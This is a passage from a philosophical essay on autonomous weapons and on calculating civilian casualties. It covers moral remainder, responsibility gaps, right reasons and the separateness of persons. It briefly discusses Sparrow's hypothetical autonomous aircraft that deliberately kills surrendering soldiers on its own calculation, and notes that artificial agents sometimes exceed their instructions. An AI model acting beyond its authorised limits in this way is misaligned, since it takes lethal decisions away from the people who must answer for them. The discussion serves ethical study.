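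McDowell's account conflicts with weighted scores in another way. He thinks that when a brave person stands firm, the danger no longer seems to them a reason to run away at all, rather than a reason that their duty outweighs. Similarly, a decent commander would give no weight to the military usefulness of the crew's grief if their families died, but in the table for that attack it counted in favour. Designers can fix this example by banning such attacks before the software weighs anything, as the ethical governor does. The problem is harder to fix when a consideration matters only in some situations, because someone has to recognise which situation this is.

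The argument's first step is weaker than it looks, because engineers no longer have to write every rule. Philosophical Disquisitions points out that a machine can work out principles from many examples. McDowell thinks people learn in a similar way. After a teacher shows a pupil a few cases and talks about them, the pupil can handle new ones without ever hearing a complete rule.

McDowell also uses an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein to explain why this might go wrong. A man adds 2 correctly up to 1,000, then continues with 1,004 and 1,008 and insists he is doing the same as before. His earlier answers gave no sign that he would do this. McDowell thinks people trust each other to continue in the same way because they share a human nature and a way of life. A machine that learned from examples does not share these, so its long run of good answers is weaker evidence than a person's would be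 of how it will handle a new kind of case. Engineers could gain more confidence by studying how the machine works inside, and McDowell allows that a scientific account of a mechanism can support predictions about what it will do.

An army might also accept worse judgment in exchange for fewer mistakes. Philosophical Disquisitions describes a hypothetical soldier who understands morality but is slow and picks the wrong target 20% of the time, and a machine that has no understanding of morality but picks the wrong one only 5% of the time. Over 1,000 attacks, the soldier makes 200 mistakes and the machine makes 50. It would be hard to justify using the soldier to the families of the 150 additional victims. But copies of the same machine may all make the same mistake in the same conditions, so many of its 50 mistakes could happen in one afternoon, before anyone noticed.

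People who are free to overrule a formula often do worse than the formula alone. The American psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a formula that accurately predicts whether a professor will go to the cinema. Anyone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the formula. But in a 1989 review of research on expert predictions, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded that experts find too many such exceptions and overrule formulas that were right. This is a good reason to let formulas make forecasts, such as how many people a bomb will kill. It is less relevant to deciding whether a headquarters is worth 50 lives, because nobody can check that judgment afterwards.

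This loss therefore comes from having to apply a fixed rule without being able to depart from it. The loss is as great when an officer has to strike whenever the forecast is below a limit as when a machine does.

### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser think it would be wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill, even if someone managed to write down the whole of morality and the machine followed it perfectly. They hold that anyone who makes such decisions in war should act for the right reasons, and that a machine does not act for reasons at all. Madock (2024), in *Robot warfare*, describes their two main examples. A racist soldier fights in a just war because he hates the enemy, but he obeys every rule. A sociopathic soldier is unmoved by killing people. Most of us would be uneasy about sending either man to fight, and the sociopath seems quite like a machine.

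Some of this unease probably comes from suspecting that the racist soldier will eventually break the rules, even though the example stipulates that he won't. Even so, something seems to be missing when a killer is indifferent. In the First World War, the British officer Robert Graves saw a German soldier taking a bath through a telescopic sight. Graves disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who killed the German. The German was a lawful target, and no rule or casualty forecast gave Graves a reason to spare him. Graves hesitated because he had noticed that the enemy was a man having a bath. Once he handed over the rifle, his hesitation no longer affected the decision, even though another person was making it.

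Ronald Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, replies that soldiers' reasons are often much worse than this. His main evidence is a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq by the Army Surgeon General's office. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. About 10% said they had mistreated non-combatants, for example by hitting someone or destroying property unnecessarily. Very angry troops were nearly twice as likely to have done so as those who were not. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* explains that Arkin wants a machine that behaves better than the average soldier, not a morally perfect one. In Communications of the ACM's *The Case for Banning Killer Robots*, he calls the present level of civilian casualties "utterly and wholly unacceptable" and says technology should help protect civilians.

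This argument is strong because a machine that feels no fear or anger will not take revenge for a dead friend, but it applies only to civilian deaths that result from such feelings. In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz (2023) cite research that attributes close to half of the civilian casualties American forces caused in Afghanistan to people misidentifying targets. A calm machine would prevent those casualties only if it were also better at recognising people.

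Renic and Schwarz also argue that some of the worst killing in history was cold and well organised. During the Second Boer War, the British hunted guerrillas in systematic drives, like a sporting shoot, and measured success by a weekly "bag" of people killed, captured and wounded. In Vietnam, American units were under pressure to report a high body count, which Wayne Smith, a medic, later said created an incentive to kill. Both systems rewarded harm to the enemy, whereas Arkin wants software that blocks unlawful attacks. These cases show that an unemotional system can be brutal if its goal is brutal, but not that every unemotional system will be.

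Arkin's argument is also compatible with the one he is answering. Acting without reasons may be better than acting out of hatred but worse than acting out of concern for the people nearby.

Madock objects that the demand for right reasons would forbid even a war fought entirely between machines in an empty area, which would kill nobody and obviously be better than an ordinary war. This objection is unconvincing because those machines would make no decisions about human lives. The demand is also less strict than Madock's example requires. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, which rejects the demand, says that Purves, Jenkins and Strawser claim only that autonomous weapons are wrong "pro tanto", meaning that there is always a reason against them, which other reasons might outweigh.

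Officers can lose sight of the right reasons too. Suppose an officer approves a strike because it is forecast to kill 19 people and the limit is 20. If someone asks why those people had to die, the officer can only answer that there were fewer than 20 of them. An army could prevent this by making the officer write down what the strike is meant to achieve. With an autonomous weapon that targets tanks, a commander can write down only why destroying tanks in general is worthwhile, because the weapon will choose the particular tank later.

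### What the decision-maker still owes

In *Political Action: The Problem of Dirty Hands* (1973), Michael Walzer imagines a newly elected leader who has always opposed torture. The police capture a rebel who probably knows where his group has hidden bombs in apartment buildings, and the leader orders the rebel tortured. Walzer thinks the order may be right but that the leader still does wrong by giving it and ought to feel guilty. The leader's "dirty hands" are an example of moral remainder.

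One argument against relying on a total is that a justified act can still wrong someone, and whoever wrongs a person owes that person something afterwards, even if only an admission. A total only ranks the options, and once the best one is chosen, the harm to its victims is treated as already offset by the benefits. A leader who thinks morality consists of finding the highest total will therefore think they have nothing left to answer for.

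Bernard Williams argued that people can owe something even when they have done nothing wrong. In *Moral Luck*, he describes a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Bystanders will feel terrible, but the driver will feel something different, which Williams called "agent-regret", because he was the one who did it. People would think less of him if he got over it too easily.

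In the invented rocket strike, the best option was to telephone the residents first, and one resident still died. Another commander might do everything possible to stop a rocket attack but fail to save one person. Each case adds one death to the total, but only the first commander killed someone, and that commander owes the family an explanation that the second does not. A formula could give extra weight to deaths the commander causes, but that would affect only which option it selects.

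Consequentialists can reasonably reply that guilt has useful effects. A commander who feels nothing after one strike may be less careful about the next, so an army that cares only about results should still want commanders who feel guilt. Walzer's leader would find this an odd reason, since people feel guilty because they believe they have done something wrong, not because guilt is useful. But the reply shows that someone can calculate before acting and still feel remorse afterwards.

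A calculation can make it easier to repair some of the harm. An army that forecast six civilian deaths in writing knows to look for six families, and can't easily claim that it never expected to hurt them. In Iraq and Afghanistan, the United States made condolence payments to families, usually no more than $2,500 per death, without admitting fault. Such payments may help a family that has lost its main earner, but they can also suggest that the matter is closed.

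How guilty people feel is a poor guide to how responsible they are. Renic and Schwarz describe Claude Eatherly, an American pilot who had a relatively minor role in the bombing of Hiroshima and was later a psychiatric patient, suffering from immense guilt. Truman, who was far more responsible, said he had never lost any sleep over the decision.

Some supporters of autonomous weapons argue that machines could spare soldiers this kind of suffering. That would help someone like Eatherly, who had not made the decision, but it would be bad if the people who ordered an attack also felt less because no soldier came home and told them about it. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that military robots will make mistakes, so they should be able to understand blame and respond to it appropriately. That could improve a robot's behaviour, but the victim's family would still need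 to hear from a person. The moral remainder disappears when people treat the total as final, and a machine makes that easier by keeping them away from the victims.

### Someone to answer for a death

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned or misidentified them. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, but it is unclear whom to try for the aircraft's decision.

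Sparrow argues that armies should not use fully autonomous weapons, because a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for each death in it, and nobody can fairly be held responsible for what these weapons do. Someone must be responsible, he argues, because killing people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin, and because their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why it happened.

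For the second premise, he considers three candidates. The designers built the machine to learn and to act in ways they could not predict, and they may have warned the army about this. The commander sent it out but did not choose the target. The machine cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it. A machine that could suffer might deserve the same moral concern as a human soldier, and there would then be little point in sending it to war in a soldier's place.

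Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reject the second premise. A child soldier also makes choices that nobody can fully predict, and may be too young to be responsible for them, but that does not excuse the adults who gave the child a gun. Similarly, someone who lets a learner drive alone is responsible if the learner crashes. On this view, the generals and politicians who deploy an unreliable machine are responsible for what it does.

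The law may well reach the same conclusion. Blycha and colleagues argue that people who deploy an artificial agent can't escape liability by saying its behaviour was unpredictable. Everyone knows that such agents sometimes exceed their instructions, so the unpredictability is a foreseeable risk. In *The Soldier's Share*, Schieman similarly thinks our existing moral understanding of war is enough to determine who is to blame.

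Champagne and Tonkens (2013) propose that a person of high enough standing could sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. This would tell the relatives who was responsible and give the signer a strong motive to insist on good testing. But a government could make a scapegoat of an officer who had no real power to delay or refuse the weapon, so the signature would mean much more if the signer had that power.

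These replies mostly succeed in finding someone who is responsible, but are less successful at finding someone to blame. Simpson and Müller compare weapons with a malaria drug that makes a few patients hallucinate. A company that sells the drug knowing this is responsible for the hallucinations, but may deserve no blame if the drug is still worth having. If a government licenses a weapon that wrongly kills a family in one attack out of every 1,000, about five families will have died after 5,000 attacks. Their relatives can find out who approved the weapon, but the explanation for the deaths will be that somebody accepted a certain rate of error.

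An army could also treat mistaken bombings by human pilots as a statistic, if planners knew roughly how often their intelligence was wrong. Large organisations can hide responsibility without autonomous weapons too. No account of the school strike in Minab suggests that a machine chose the school by itself, yet months later the American government had not publicly accepted responsibility. The gap in responsibility comes partly from delegating to machines, but also from spreading a decision across many people and treating the resulting mistakes as a statistic.

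Putting the weight given to civilian deaths in writing can help close the gap in accountability. If an order allows 20 civilian deaths for each fighter, a court or a journalist who obtains the order can ask who signed it and why the figure was not 5. In *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, MacIntosh (2016) goes further and argues that the values behind the rule of law require automating the rule of law itself.

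But machines do not necessarily share the advantages of written rules. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that even experts usually cannot tell which patterns a machine-learning system has used to reach a decision. He also mentions the reply that people are often bad at explaining their own decisions, so it may be unfair to demand more from a machine. That is a reasonable defence of using such a system for medical scans, where doctors can check the results, but it does not help the relatives of someone the system has killed. They would have no written weight to challenge and no person who could try to explain the decision. Outsiders can't inspect a written weight either if the army keeps it secret.

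### The people inside the total

John Rawls objected that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". He and Robert Nozick both argued that a gain to one person does not make up for a loss to another, an objection philosophers call the separateness of persons. If they are right, anyone who decides by adding up gains and losses across people ignores something that matters morally.

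Suppose a strike would kill one civilian and spare 100,000 other people a day without electricity. If a day without electricity counts as one fifty-thousandth of a death, the benefits are worth two deaths, so the strike is justified. Most people would find this appalling, because none of the 100,000 would otherwise lose anything comparable to a life. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon therefore suggested comparing people's objections one at a time, in which case the civilian who would be killed has the strongest objection.

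But this method, applied strictly, takes no account of how many people are affected. If each person's objection counts separately, 20 people who face death have no stronger case than one. The philosopher John Taurek accepted this in 1977 and said he would toss a coin to decide whether to save one stranger or five. Few people would want a commander to do that. A more plausible view is that losses of similar seriousness can be added up, but no number of small inconveniences can outweigh a death. A planner can easily build this into a formula by leaving out power cuts whenever lives are at stake, so a calculation does not have to make the mistake in the example.

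A total can also hide who bears the danger. Suppose a new weapon reduces civilian deaths in a war from 100 to 60. Deaths fall from 90 to 10 in the western valley but rise from 10 to 50 in the eastern valley. Simpson and Müller argue that the main moral question about autonomous weapons is whether they redistribute risk fairly, and they think some of these weapons would. People in the eastern valley could reasonably ask why they should die for the benefit of the west. A planner can answer them only by doing a separate calculation for each valley.

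Some critics think the loss lies in the killing itself. Robert Sparrow's later paper, *Robots and Respect* (2016), draws on Thomas Nagel's idea that hostility is a relation between people to argue that a machine can't show an enemy the respect this relation requires. Sparrow admits that if the machine is only a tool that people use to kill, the argument depends on social convention. Conventions matter, since armies already treat some ways of killing as disrespectful. But they can change, and it is not obvious that a person who fires a missile from hundreds of miles away shows more respect than one who uses an autonomous weapon. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, ask whether such objections also apply to long-distance weapons guided by people.

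Renic and Schwarz are more concerned with what happens to people who kill as part of a system. They draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who studied how ordinary people come to take part in massacres. He found that moral restraint weakens when an authority approves the killing, when the killing becomes routine, and when the killers stop seeing their victims as human. Routine weakens restraint by removing the moments when someone might stop and ask a question. An American intelligence source said that analysts in the drone programme tracked a man as a "selector", a piece of data that identified him, for so long that they stopped using his name.

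Those analysts were people, so this loss can occur without an autonomous weapon. Renic and Schwarz accept this, but argue that such weapons would make it worse by classifying people automatically and leaving operators only seconds to object. This is plausible, but most of their evidence comes from wars and atrocities in which racism or official policy had already made the victims seem worthless, so it is hard to tell how much the system itself added.

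The best argument for calculating is that human sympathy responds poorly to numbers. In a 2007 experiment, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic gave people $5 and asked them to donate some of it to fight hunger in Africa. People who read about one seven-year-old girl in Mali gave $2.38 on average, while people who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. In an earlier study by Slovic and others, people said how many lives a $10 million medical grant would have to save to be worthwhile. When 15,000 people were at risk, the median answer was 9,000 lives. When 290,000 were at risk, it was 100,000, about 11 times as many for the same grant.

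If commanders feel the same way, each person killed in a large attack will matter less to them than the victim of a small one. This seems to have happened with the Americans who supported a nuclear attack on an Iranian city almost as readily when it would kill two million people as when it would kill 100,000. A formula that counts each death equally avoids this problem, because two million deaths count as 20 times as bad as 100,000.

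The evidence on single victims is weaker than it once seemed. In 2023, Maximilian Maier and colleagues published a much larger replication of the 2007 experiment. It found no difference between donations in response to the girl and donations in response to the statistics, although the donations were hypothetical. There is stronger evidence that people respond too little to large numbers of victims.

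One result from the original experiment also supports the critics of calculation. Participants who read about the girl and the statistics together gave only $1.43. The figures seem to have reduced their sympathy for the girl without making them care more about the millions. If so, officers who work with totals all day may become better at choosing between two strikes but less likely to phone the residents first.
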